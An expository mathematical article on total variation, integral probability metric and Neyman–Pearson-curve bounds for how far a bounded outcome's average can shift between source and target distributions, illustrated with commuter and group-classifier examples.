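# How far a policy's expected outcome can move under distribution shift: total variation and integral probability metric bounds for bounded outcomes

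## The basic inequality: bounded outcomes, total variation and classes of test functions

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a policy is tested and those in which it is used, as when one hospital tests a treatment rule on its own patients and another hospital adopts it. The average result usually changes, and without further assumptions it can change by any amount, because a situation that was very rare in testing may be common in use and may go extremely badly there. If every result must fall within a known interval, the average can change by at most the width of the interval times a distance between the two sets of conditions. Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, list research areas that rely on bounds of this form, including generalisation from training data to test data, the alignment of language models, fairness between groups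 and privacy.

A policy is any fixed rule that turns a situation into an action, a prediction, a treatment or a text. The source distribution Q describes the situations in which the policy was measured, and the target distribution P describes the situations in which it will run. The outcome function f gives the policy's result in each situation. Its values lie between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, and the range is R = b − a. The policy's expected outcome, also called its value, is the average of f, written E_Q[f] under Q and E_P[f] under P.

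Suppose a commuter's policy is to cycle to work on dry and rainy days and take the bus when it snows. The trip takes 20 minutes in dry weather, 30 in rain and 50 by bus, so R is 50 − 20 = 30 minutes. The commuter timed the trips in autumn and wants to know how long they will take in winter.

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, the source Q | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Winter, the target P | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
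| Minutes, the outcome f | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The average trip takes 26 minutes in autumn and 33 in winter, a difference of 7. If the commuter didn't know the time for each kind of weather, only that every trip takes between 20 and 50 minutes, they could still use the two rows of weather probabilities to show that the averages differ by at most 9 minutes.

### Total variation distance

The distance behind that figure is the total variation distance, TV. It has four equivalent forms:

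$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|=1-\sum_x\min\{p(x),q(x)\}=\min\Pr(X\neq Y)$$

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of situation x under P and Q, and integrals replace the sums when situations are continuous. The first form is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event A. In the example, the event with the largest difference is "rain or snow", which has probability 0.7 in winter and 0.4 in autumn, a difference of 0.3.

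The second form is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2)/2, which is also 0.3. The two forms agree because both distributions sum to 1, so P's total excess in some situations equals its total shortfall in others. The event with the largest gap includes all of the excess and none of the shortfall, so its gap is half the total difference.

The third form subtracts the overlap between the two distributions from 1. The overlap is 0.3 on dry days, 0.3 on rainy days and 0.1 on snowy days, or 0.7 in total, so the total variation is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

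The fourth uses a coupling, which is any joint procedure for drawing a winter day X and an autumn day Y such that X on its own follows P and Y on its own follows Q. The aim is to make the two days match as often as possible. The best coupling makes them match with probability 0.7, the overlap between P and Q. In the remaining 0.3 of draws, the autumn day is dry and the winter day is rainy (0.1) or snowy (0.2). No coupling does better, because for any event A, the gap P(A) − Q(A) is at most the probability that X lies in A and Y does not, which can only happen when the two days differ.

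### The proof, and when the bound is exact

Write the change in the expected outcome as a sum over situations:

$$E_P[f]-E_Q[f]=\sum_x f(x)\,(p(x)-q(x))$$

The differences p(x) − q(x) add up to zero, so subtracting any constant from f leaves the sum alone. Subtract the midpoint of the range, m = (a + b)/2. The shifted outcome f(x) − m is never further from zero than R/2. Hence

$$|E_P[f]-E_Q[f]|\le\sum_x|f(x)-m|\,|p(x)-q(x)|\le\frac R2\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|=R\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

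In the commuter example, the midpoint is 35, the shifted outcomes are −15, −5 and +15, and the bound is 15 × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 9 minutes. Without subtracting the midpoint, the same argument would use the largest raw value, 50, and give a bound of 50 × 0.6 = 30 minutes, which is the full width of the outcome range.

The joint draw also proves the bound. We can pair winter and autumn days so that the two differ only 30% of the time. Matching days have the same trip time, and trip times in a mismatched pair differ by at most 30 minutes, so the averages differ by at most 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes.

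Both inequalities in the proof become equalities only when f equals b wherever the target has more mass than the source and a wherever it has less, or the reverse. Where p and q agree, f can take any value in [a, b]. If rain had also forced the commuter onto the 50-minute bus, the averages would have been 32 and 41, and the difference of 9 would have equaled the bound. Such an f exists for every pair of distributions, so the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound can be guaranteed from R and TV alone.

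The shortfall is easy to compute when it exists. For a rise in the average it equals

$$\sum_{p>q}(p-q)(b-f)+\sum_{p<q}(q-p)(f-a)$$

In the example, the 2 minutes of slack between 7 and 9 come entirely from rain, where the target has 0.1 more mass and f is 20 minutes below the top of its range (0.1 × 20 = 2). Graded outcomes will usually leave some slack. A binary outcome leaves none if it is a success wherever the target has more mass and a failure wherever it has less, or the reverse.

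The bound can also extend beyond the range of possible outcomes. If the autumn average is 26 minutes, a change of up to nine minutes either way gives an interval of 17 to 35 minutes, but no trip takes under 20. The lower bound is therefore vacuous, meaning no stronger than what the range already implies. A sharper bound that uses the source average partly fixes this.

### Integral probability metrics

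The proof used a single fact about f, its range. Other facts about f go with other distances. Müller (1997), in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions*, gave the family its present name and a common theory. Choose a class F of functions, the test-function class. The integral probability metric, or IPM, for that class is the largest difference in expectation that any of its members shows:

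$$d_F(P,Q)=\sup_{g\in F}|E_P[g]-E_Q[g]|$$

(The supremum, sup, is the maximum, or the least upper limit where no member attains one.) The bound on the outcome follows almost from the definition. If f equals c times some function g in the class, plus a constant, then

$$|E_P[f]-E_Q[f]|\le c\cdot d_F(P,Q)$$

because the constant cancels and g is one of the functions over which the supremum runs. The smallest c that works is the price of fitting f into the class. A larger class makes the distance larger, or leaves it alone, and makes c smaller or leaves it alone.

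Müller showed that enlarging a class of test functions sometimes leaves the IPM unchanged. Each IPM has a maximal class that produces the same distance, and this class contains every constant shift of its members. The midpoint trick uses such a shift. Of all the shifted versions of f, the one centred on zero has the smallest maximum absolute value, so it needs the least scaling to fit into a class of functions bounded in absolute value.

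Müller gives the classes for TV, the Kolmogorov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions) and the Wasserstein-1 distance, which the paper calls the Kantorovich metric. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), a paper on learning policies from recorded data, adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose class comes from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are. The last column applies each distance to the commuter example, with dry, rain and snow at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and a kernel that equals 1 for identical weather and 0 otherwise.

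| Distance | Test-function class | Multiplier c for an outcome f | Commuter's bound, in minutes (true move 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | Functions with values in an interval of width 1 | The range R | 30 × 0.3 = 9.0 |
| Wasserstein-1 | Functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance | Steepest change of f per unit of distance | 20 × 0.5 = 10.0 |
| MMD | Functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space | Norm of f, after the best constant shift | 21.6 × 0.374 = 8.1 |
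| Kolmogorov | Steps on a line, 0 below a threshold and 1 from it onwards | Total up-and-down movement of f | 30 × 0.3 = 9.0 |

MMD gives the best bound here, but its multiplier uses every value of f, and anyone who has those values and both weather distributions can compute the winter average directly. The TV bound requires the least knowledge of f. Yu and colleagues prefer it for that reason, since rewards are usually bounded in practice, while an assumption about how steeply a policy's value changes is generally impossible to verify in their setting. However, TV ignores how close two situations are. If every source case is at exactly 20.00 degrees and every target case at 20.01, TV is 1, its largest possible value, and Wasserstein-1 is 0.01. The TV bound is then useless for an outcome that varies smoothly with temperature, and the Wasserstein bound is excellent. If the outcome instead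 jumps at 20.005 degrees, its steepness has no limit, so the Wasserstein bound is useless and the TV bound is better.

*Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) derives an upper bound on MMD in terms of TV. If the kernel's value for any situation paired with itself is at most K, every function of norm at most 1 takes values between −√K and √K. Its range is therefore at most 2√K, so the MMD is at most 2√K times TV.

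### A factor of two

Many authors define TV without the half, as the full summed difference, which runs from 0 to 2. The bound is then R/2 times TV, which is correct as long as the definition and the inequality use the same convention. Müller uses the summed difference, with a matching class of functions whose range is at most 2. *An introduction to Coupling* (2025) defines TV as twice the largest difference in any event's probability and correctly pairs it with functions between −1 and 1. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (2025) also takes the full integral, and bounds the change in the average of a squared function by the largest square times TV. That bound holds but is twice as large as necessary, since a square lies between 0 and its maximum and the multiplier in this convention only needs to be half the range.

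Mixing conventions in the other direction produces a false statement. The appendix of MOPO defines TV as the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under P and Q, which lies between 0 and 1, and then equates it with the supremum of the difference in averages over functions bounded by 1 in absolute value. That supremum is 2 TV. For example, if P is concentrated on one situation and Q on another, and f is 1 on the first and −1 on the second, the averages of f differ by 2 while TV is 1. The main text repeats the mistake in its bound on the error of a learned simulator, which multiplies TV by the largest possible absolute value of a policy's long-run reward. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, the multiplier should be twice that. If they are never negative, the range of the long-run reward equals its largest value and the published bound is correct. The practical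 algorithm takes the weight of its penalty as an input and estimates the simulator's error by a heuristic, so the mistake affects the theory more than the experiments.

The same factor-of-two error appears in two other sources. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) defines TV with the factor of 1/2 and bounds a difference in expectations by the largest absolute value of f times TV. This bound fails on the same two-point example but holds for losses between 0 and 1. A set of lecture notes, *Integral Probability Metrics* (2025), uses Müller's class of functions with range at most 2 but defines TV as the largest difference in probability over events, so its bound is half the range times TV when it should be the full range times TV. As the notes point out, adding a constant to f doesn't change a difference in expectations, so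 any bound that grows when a constant is added is loose.

To find the factor that multiplies a paper's TV in the bound, one can compute that TV for two distributions that have no situations in common. The factor is R if the result is 1 and R/2 if it is 2.

### What the distance has to cover

In the example so far, the weather determined the trip time. In most applications, the outcome depends on the characteristics researchers record for each case and on other things too. The distance in the bound must therefore be between distributions of everything the outcome depends on.

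Suppose a road closure in winter adds ten minutes to every bicycle trip and leaves the bus alone. Dry days now take 30 minutes, rainy days 40 and snowy days 50, and the winter average is 40. It has moved by 14 minutes. The distance between the two weather distributions is still 0.3, and 30 × 0.3 is still 9, so a bound from the weather alone fails. Let f_Q(x) and f_P(x) be the average outcome given characteristics x in the source and in the target. Then

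$$E_P[Y]-E_Q[Y]=\big(E_P[f_Q]-E_Q[f_Q]\big)+E_P[f_P-f_Q]$$

where Y is the outcome itself. The first bracket is the effect of a different mix of characteristics, 7 minutes here, and R times the TV between characteristics limits it. The last term is the effect of different outcomes given the same characteristics, also 7 minutes here, and no distance between characteristics limits it at all. A bound from characteristics alone therefore needs the assumption that outcomes given characteristics stay fixed, which the literature calls covariate shift. Without it, the distance has to compare characteristics and outcomes jointly. That joint TV is at most the TV between characteristics plus the average, over target cases, of the TV between the two outcome distributions given those characteristics.

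Enabe and Provasi found this problem in real data. They built a certificate, an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target, from source cases reweighted so that their characteristics match the target's. It rests on the same assumption, though it is not a TV bound. They tested it on income data from five pairs of US states and on a bank's marketing records, requiring the limit to hold in at least 0.90 of repeated runs. It held in every run on the three splits where the share of positive cases stayed the same. On the other three, that share moved by 0.06, 0.14 and 0.42, and the limit held in 0.40, 0.30 and 0.00 of runs, respectively. Six splits are few, and the share of positives is only a proxy for whether the assumption holds, since a change in characteristics can move it too. Still, the limit failed where we would expect from the theory, and a shift of six percentage points was enough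 to make it fail in most runs.

The opposite mistake is to describe situations in too much detail. If the description includes the calendar date as well as the weather, no autumn day is also a winter day, so TV jumps to 1 and the bound becomes 30 minutes, which is vacuous. The date does not affect the trip time once the weather is known, but TV counts any difference between the distributions.

By the data processing inequality, if draws from P and from Q go through the same procedure, deterministic or random, the TV between the results is at most the TV between the inputs. When the two inputs in the joint draw agree, the procedure can give both the same result, so the results disagree no more often than the inputs did. Dropping the date is one such procedure, and applying the policy and recording only the outcome is another. The TV between the two outcome distributions therefore gives the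 smallest bound.

How much smaller depends on f. If the commuter has good waterproofs, rainy trips also take 20 minutes, and only two outcomes remain. A trip takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 in autumn and 0.7 in winter, and 50 minutes otherwise. The TV between these outcome distributions is 0.2, so the bound is 6 minutes, which is exactly how far the average moves. The TV between the weather distributions is still 0.3, which gives a bound of 9 minutes. But anyone who can see the outcome distribution in the target can average it and doesn't need a bound. The useful distances compare variables between the full weather and the outcome, such as whether it snows. This commuter's travel time depends only on whether it snows, and a forecast can give the chance of snow before winter starts.

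### From KL divergence to total variation

Often nobody knows TV, but somebody knows the KL divergence, the average of the log likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The likelihood ratio at x is p(x)/q(x), and the logarithm is natural throughout. KL is convenient for models that assign explicit probabilities, and it adds up along a sequence of steps, which TV does not. Two inequalities turn it into a bound on TV. Pinsker's inequality is

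$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$$

and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}$$

The second bound has a short proof. The sum of min{p, q} over all situations is 1 − TV, and the sum of max{p, q} is 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their product, 1 − TV², is at least the square of the sum of √(pq). That sum is the average of √(q/p) under P, and its logarithm is at least −KL/2 because the logarithm is concave. So 1 − TV² is at least e^(−KL), which means TV is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)).

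Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound when KL is below about 1.6, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that. At KL = 0.1 the bounds are 0.22 and 0.31, respectively. At KL = 2 Pinsker's bound reaches 1 and becomes vacuous, while Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.93 and stays below 1 for any finite KL. In practice, a bound of 0.93 of the outcome range is seldom useful.

TV is symmetric and KL is not, so KL in either direction gives a valid bound on TV, and we can use the smaller one. For the commuter, KL(P‖Q) is 0.237 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.220. Pinsker's inequality gives bounds of 10.3 and 9.9 minutes, compared with 9 from TV itself. The choice of direction can matter far more. If one winter day in a hundred brings hail and autumn had none, KL(P‖Q) is infinite and neither inequality gives a useful bound from it, but KL(Q‖P) barely changes and TV rises by at most 0.01.

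## A classifier meets a different mix of groups

A classifier's overall accuracy is an average over the people it classifies, so it can change when the mix of people changes, even if its accuracy on each group stays the same. Kulynych and Asoodeh work through a small example with three groups, here called A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the source population, Q | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
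| Share of the target population, P | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio, target share over source share | 0.57 | 1 | 4 |

The outcome function f gives the accuracy within each group, which lies between 0 and 1, so the range R is 1. These accuracies are the same in both populations, but nobody has measured them separately. A buyer could be in this position if the vendor publishes only an overall accuracy figure and a description of the test population.

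TV is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. If the source accuracy is 0.5, the TV bound puts the target accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8.

### Which group accuracies reach the limit

Write a_A, a_B and a_C for the three accuracies. The change in overall accuracy is

$$E_P[f]-E_Q[f]=(0.4-0.7)\,a_A+(0.2-0.2)\,a_B+(0.4-0.1)\,a_C=0.3\,(a_C-a_A)$$

Group B does not affect the change in accuracy because its share is the same in both populations. The accuracy rises by the full 0.3 only if the classifier is right about everyone in C and wrong about everyone in A, which makes the source accuracy 0.1 + 0.2 a_B, between 0.1 and 0.3. It falls by 0.3 only if the classifier is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in C, which puts the source accuracy between 0.7 and 0.9.

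At a source accuracy of 0.5 neither is possible. Even perfect accuracy in B and C contributes only 0.3 to the source average, so at least 0.2 has to come from A and the classifier can't be wrong about everyone there. The interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is therefore wider than it needs to be. At a source accuracy of 0.9, though, the lower end of the TV bound is exact, because a classifier that is right about everyone in A and B and wrong about everyone in C scores 0.9 in the source and 0.6 in the target.

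### Filling the groups in order

The highest target accuracy consistent with a source accuracy of 0.5 comes from making the classifier right about one group after another, starting with the highest likelihood ratio, until its source accuracy reaches 0.5. Being right about a whole group adds the group's source share to source accuracy and its target share to target accuracy, so the likelihood ratio is the target accuracy gained per unit of source accuracy.

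1. Group C has a ratio of 4. Full accuracy there costs 0.1 and adds 0.4 to the target accuracy. The remaining budget is 0.4.
2. Group B has a ratio of 1. Full accuracy costs 0.2 and adds 0.2, so the target accuracy is 0.6 and the remaining budget is 0.2.
3. Group A has a ratio of 4/7. The last 0.2 pays for an accuracy of 0.2/0.7 = 2/7 in this group, which adds 0.4 × 2/7 = 0.114.

The total is 0.714. Any other division of the budget moves some of it from a group with a higher ratio to one with a lower ratio, which can only reduce the total. Kulynych and Asoodeh point out that this is the fractional knapsack problem, which is solved by filling a bag of limited capacity with divisible goods, starting with those that have the most value per unit of weight.

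Applying the same steps to errors gives the lowest target accuracy. The source error rate is also 0.5, so the target error rate is at most 0.714 and the accuracy is at least 0.286. In this worst case, the classifier is wrong about everyone in B and C and right about 5/7 of A. The interval is now 0.29 to 0.71.

The same procedure can use further information. Suppose the vendor has measured an accuracy of 0.6 in group A, the largest one. Group A then contributes 0.42 to the source accuracy and 0.24 to the target accuracy, which leaves 0.08 of the source accuracy to come from B and C. The target accuracy is 0.56 if all of that comes from C and 0.32 if it all comes from B, so knowing group A's accuracy narrows the interval to 0.32–0.56.

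### The integral probability boundary

The filling procedure works for any source accuracy α, and the results form a curve with three straight pieces:

$$g(\alpha)=\begin{cases}4\alpha & 0\le\alpha\le0.1\\ \alpha+0.3 & 0.1\le\alpha\le0.3\\ 0.6+\tfrac47(\alpha-0.3) & 0.3\le\alpha\le1\end{cases}$$

Each piece belongs to one group, and its slope is that group's likelihood ratio.

Kulynych and Asoodeh define this kind of curve for any test-function class F. The tight integral probability boundary, or IPB, is

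$$g(\alpha)=\sup\{E_P[f] : f\in F,\ E_Q[f]\le\alpha\}$$

The tight boundary g(α) is the highest target average any function in the class can have if its source average is at most α. So E_P[f] ≤ g(E_Q[f]) for every f in the class. Any function that is nowhere below g is also a valid boundary, though a looser one. The tight boundary never decreases as α grows, and it is concave (its slope never increases) if the class contains every weighted average of its members. If the class also contains 1 − f whenever it contains f, the lowest possible target average for a source average of at least α is 1 − g(1 − α). This generalizes the calculation with error rates.

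| Source accuracy | Target accuracy, TV bound | Target accuracy, IPB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 to 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.11 to 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 to 1 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The two bounds differ most when the source accuracy is close to 0 or 1. No group is more than four times as common in the target as in the source, so an error rate of 1% can grow to at most 4%. The TV bound gives a limit of 31%. Kulynych and Asoodeh therefore recommend the curve for rare events, safety failures and small groups.

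The height of the curve above the diagonal, g(α) − α, is the largest possible rise at source average α. Here it climbs to 0.3 at α = 0.1, stays there until α = 0.3, and then shrinks to zero at α = 1. For any P and Q, the maximum height equals TV because the slope of the curve is a likelihood ratio. The height grows while the filling procedure uses situations that are more common in the target and shrinks once it reaches situations that are less common there. The TV bound uses this maximum at every source average.

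### What the sharper bound depends on

Two pairs of populations can have the same TV and very different curves. Suppose the source contains only group A, and the target is 70% group A and 30% a group absent from the source. TV is again 0.3, but the likelihood ratio for the new group is infinite. An accuracy of 0.99 in the source can then fall to 0.693 in the target, close to the TV bound of 0.69. The source average can rule out large failures only in groups that the source included.

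Small errors in the inputs also matter more. Near an accuracy of 1, the lower limit has a slope of 4, so if the true source accuracy is 0.94 instead of the measured 0.95, the guaranteed target accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.76. If group C makes up 8% of the source instead of the 10% the vendor reported, and A makes up 72%, the highest ratio rises to 5. A source error rate of 1% can then become 5% in the target, while TV only rises from 0.30 to 0.32.

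The choice of groups can also make a bound fail. Suppose the vendor reports B and C as one group, with a source share of 0.3 and a target share of 0.6. TV is still 0.3, but the highest ratio is now 2, so for a source error rate of 5%, the curve gives a limit of 10% in the target. If all the errors are in C, where the classifier is wrong half the time, the error rate is 5% in the source but 20% in the target. The limit fails because C grows from a third of the merged group to two thirds, which changes the group's accuracy. The TV bound of 35% still holds here because B and C are both at least as common in the target as in the source.

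### The curve of the best test

The curve is much older than its new name and comes from a different problem, that of deciding from a person's group alone whether the person was drawn from the source or the target. For each group, let f be the probability that a statistical test returns "target". Then E_Q[f] is the false positive rate, the chance of returning "target" for someone from the source, and E_P[f] is the true positive rate. Every function of the group with values between 0 and 1 defines such a test, so the highest target average for a given source average is the highest true positive rate for a given false positive rate.

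Neyman and Pearson solved this problem in 1933. The best test labels an example "target" when its likelihood ratio is above some threshold and "source" when it is below, and flips a weighted coin when the ratio equals the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5, the best test for the three groups always labels B and C "target" and labels A "target" 2/7 of the time. These rates equal the accuracies that the filling procedure produced.

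An ROC curve plots true positive rates against false positive rates, and the IPB for functions between 0 and 1 is the best ROC curve any test can have. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) shows that any other ROC curve can come from mixing best tests with tests that ignore the evidence. A test that ignores the evidence corresponds to a classifier with the same accuracy in every group, whose overall accuracy doesn't change when the mix of groups does. Mixing the extreme accuracies (2/7, 1, 1) equally with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives a source accuracy of 0.5 and a target accuracy of 0.607. Changing the proportions gives every target accuracy between 0.5 and 0.714, and the same method works on the lower side, so the interval has no gaps.

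The coin flip matters when there are only a few groups. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) defines the Neyman–Pearson test for a threshold t as the set of situations where the target density exceeds t times the source density, with no coin flip. For the three groups, this gives only the corners of the curve, at (0, 0), (0.1, 0.4), (0.3, 0.6) and (1, 1). Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, also define the curve using tests without coin flips. They call it the Neyman–Pearson function, a name they credit to Torgersen (1991). Taken literally, their definition gives 0.6 at a false positive rate of 0.5, because the best such test answers "target" for B and C only. They then describe the same curve as the lower envelope of a family of lines, which gives 0.714. The two versions agree if tests may flip coins or if the likelihood ratio varies continuously.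 Accuracy within a group can take any value between 0 and 1, so 0.714 is the right figure for the classifier.

### Lines that trace the curve

The lines come from a quantity called the hockey-stick divergence, which Kulynych and Asoodeh define for each number γ ≥ 0 as

$$E_\gamma(P\|Q)=\sup_A\,[P(A)-\gamma\,Q(A)]=\sum_x\max\{p(x)-\gamma q(x),\,0\}$$

The name comes from the graph of max{r − γ, 0} as a function of the likelihood ratio r, which is flat up to γ and then rises. At γ = 1 the divergence is TV. For any f with values between 0 and 1, the difference E_P[f] − γE_Q[f] is largest when f is 1 wherever p exceeds γq and 0 wherever it is smaller, so

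$$E_P[f]\le E_\gamma(P\|Q)+\gamma\,E_Q[f]$$

This is a line with slope γ that lies on or above the whole curve. The TV bound is the line with slope 1. At each source average, the lowest of these lines equals the curve. This is because the best test for that source average also maximises E_P[f] − γE_Q[f] when γ is the test's threshold, so the line with that slope touches the curve at that point.

For the three groups, three slopes are enough, and they are the three likelihood ratios:

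| Slope γ | E_γ | Line | Height at source accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/7 | 0.429 | 0.429 + 0.571α | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 + α | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 4α | 2 |

Reid and Williamson describe the same lines in other terms. They give the target a prior probability π and find the smallest possible chance of misjudging where a person came from. Their slope is (1 − π)/π. When π = 1/2, the slope is 1 and the smallest chance of error is (1 − TV)/2, or 0.35 for the three groups. Polyanskiy, Poor and Verdú (2010), in *Channel Coding Rate in the Finite Blocklength Regime*, use the same reasoning to bound how much information a short code can carry over a noisy channel. One of their proofs minimizes a weighted sum of two kinds of decoding error by comparing a likelihood ratio with the ratio of the weights.

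The same lines appear in differential privacy, which guarantees that the output of an analysis reveals little about any one person in the dataset. In its standard form, the probability of any event is at most e^ε times its probability under a dataset that differs in one person's record, plus δ. Each such guarantee is a line with slope e^ε and starting height δ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) replaces the two parameters with a curve and proves that it is equivalent to an infinite collection of (ε, δ) guarantees. The curve shows the smallest false negative rate for each false positive rate, which is 1 − g, so it is upside down compared with the IPB.

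They also use Blackwell's 1950 theorem to explain why the curve holds more information than any single distance. If one pair of distributions has a curve at least as high everywhere as another pair's, some procedure, possibly random, turns the first pair into the second. Two pairs with identical curves can therefore be turned into each other, so every distance that obeys the data processing inequality gives them the same value.

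Kulynych and Asoodeh credit these earlier forms to Polyanskiy's 2010 doctoral thesis, Reid and Williamson, Dong and colleagues, Sason and Verdú (2016), and Agrawal and Horel (2021), and say that several of these researchers studied the curve independently. Their own work extends it from all functions with values between 0 and 1 to other classes of test functions, and supplies ways of estimating it.

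### A curve from KL divergence alone

When only the KL divergence is available, the source average can still sharpen the bound. For any t > 0 and any f between 0 and 1, a standard lower bound on KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\ \ge\ t\,E_P[f]-E_Q[e^{tf}-1]$$

Since e^(tf) − 1 is convex in f, it is at most f(e^t − 1). Rearranging and choosing the best t gives a valid boundary:

$$g(\alpha)=\inf_{t>0}\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\alpha\,(e^t-1)}{t}$$

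For the three groups, KL(P‖Q) is 0.331. If the source error rate is 1%, this formula limits the target error rate to 17%. Pinsker's inequality, which does not use the source average, gives 42% from the same KL, and the TV bound gives 31%. The exact limit is 4%, so much of the possible tightening requires knowing the individual likelihood ratios.

### When the source average adds nothing

If a test-function class contains −f and f + c for every function f in the class and every constant c, the source average gives no information about how far the average can move. Adding a constant to the function whose average changes most between the two distributions can give it any observed source average. The new function is still in the class, and its average changes by the same amount. The tight boundary is therefore g(α) = α + d_F(P, Q), and the IPM already gives the best possible bound.

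The main example is the class of Lipschitz functions, whose steepness is limited, and it corresponds to the Wasserstein-1 distance. Suppose the commuter from the previous section knows only that trips average 26 minutes in autumn and that trip times change by at most 20 minutes from dry to rain and from rain to snow. The winter average is then between 16 and 36 minutes. It can reach 36 because times of 16 minutes in dry weather, 36 in rain and 56 in snow fit the autumn average.

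The TV bound also depends on whether the class is closed under adding constants. If the commuter knows only that their longest and shortest trips differ by at most 30 minutes, the class is closed, and the interval stays at 17 to 35 minutes. If they know that every trip takes between 20 and 50 minutes, the class isn't closed. Both classes have the same IPM, 30 times TV, but the second has a more informative curve. On a scale where 20 minutes is 0 and 50 minutes is 1, the autumn average is 0.2. The filling procedure assigns 0.1 of this to snow and 0.1 to rain, which gives an upper limit of 0.3 + 0.1 × 4/3 = 0.433, or 33 minutes. The lower limit is 23 minutes.

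The upper limit equals the true winter average because the filling procedure produces the commuter's actual times of 20, 30 and 50 minutes. The TV bound's 2 minutes of slack disappear because, with an autumn average of 26 minutes, longer trips in the rain would require shorter trips in the snow.

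## Guarantees for every population within a given total variation distance

Unlike the buyer of the classifier, a hospital adopting a treatment rule for next year's patients doesn't know how common each group will be. It may know the source population completely, including the outcome in each situation, and assume only that TV(P, Q) is at most some radius r. A radius of 0.1 means that replacing at most a tenth of the source population could produce the target. A guarantee then has to hold for every target within the radius.

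### The worst target

A target at distance t from the source has t less probability mass in some situations and t more in others. The average falls most if the missing cases had the best outcomes and the extra cases all have the worst one. Moving more mass in this way never raises the average, so the worst target uses the whole radius. Let T_r be the average outcome among the best r share of the source, and a* the lowest outcome that any situation can produce. Then

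$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le r}E_P[f]=E_Q[f]-r\,(T_r-a^*)$$

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of methods for choosing decisions by their worst case over a set of distributions, give the same result for a loss ℓ, where high values are bad:

$$\max_{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le r}E_P[\ell]=r\cdot\max\ell+(1-r)\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-r}(\ell)$$

CVaR is the conditional value-at-risk. At level β it is the average loss over the worst β share of source cases. The formal definition also covers ties at the edge of that share:

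$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\ell)=\min_\tau\Big\{\tau+\tfrac1\beta\,E_Q[\max(\ell-\tau,0)]\Big\}$$

The best τ is the loss at the edge of the worst β share. Risk managers usually look at a small share, such as the worst 5%, but here the level is 1 − r, so the average covers everyone except the luckiest r. (The survey's commentary on the theorem describes the mass as coming from cases with high losses. That is a slip, and the proof correctly moves the lowest losses.)

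Suppose the commuter knows the trip times and the autumn weather, but about winter knows only that its weather distribution is within total variation distance 0.3 of autumn's. In the worst case, 30% of days change from dry to snowy. These days contribute 0.3 × 50 = 15 minutes to the winter average. The slowest 70% of autumn days, which average 28.6 minutes, stay the same and contribute another 20, so the winter average is at most 35 minutes. In the best case, all the snowy days and two thirds of the rainy ones become dry, and the average is 21 minutes. The actual winter average, 33 minutes, lies between these bounds.

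### When the fall is the full R times r

The commuter's upper limit is 30 × 0.3 = 9 minutes above the autumn average, but the lower limit is only 5 minutes below it. The average can fall by the full R times r only if T_r = b and a* = a, meaning that at least an r share of the source has the highest possible outcome and some situation produces the lowest. Only 0.1 of autumn days have the longest trip, so the average can't fall by 9 minutes. It can rise by 9 minutes because more than 0.3 of autumn days have the shortest trip and some have the longest.

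The table shows three outcome distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The target can contain outcomes of 0, and r is 0.1.

| Source outcomes | Source average | Average of the best tenth | Worst average within TV 0.1 | Fall | Worst case if people only join | Worst case if people only leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at 1, 20% at 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.778 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
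| Everyone at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The last two rows have the same source average, but the average can fall almost twice as far in one as in the other. Anyone who knows only the source average has to use the larger drop.

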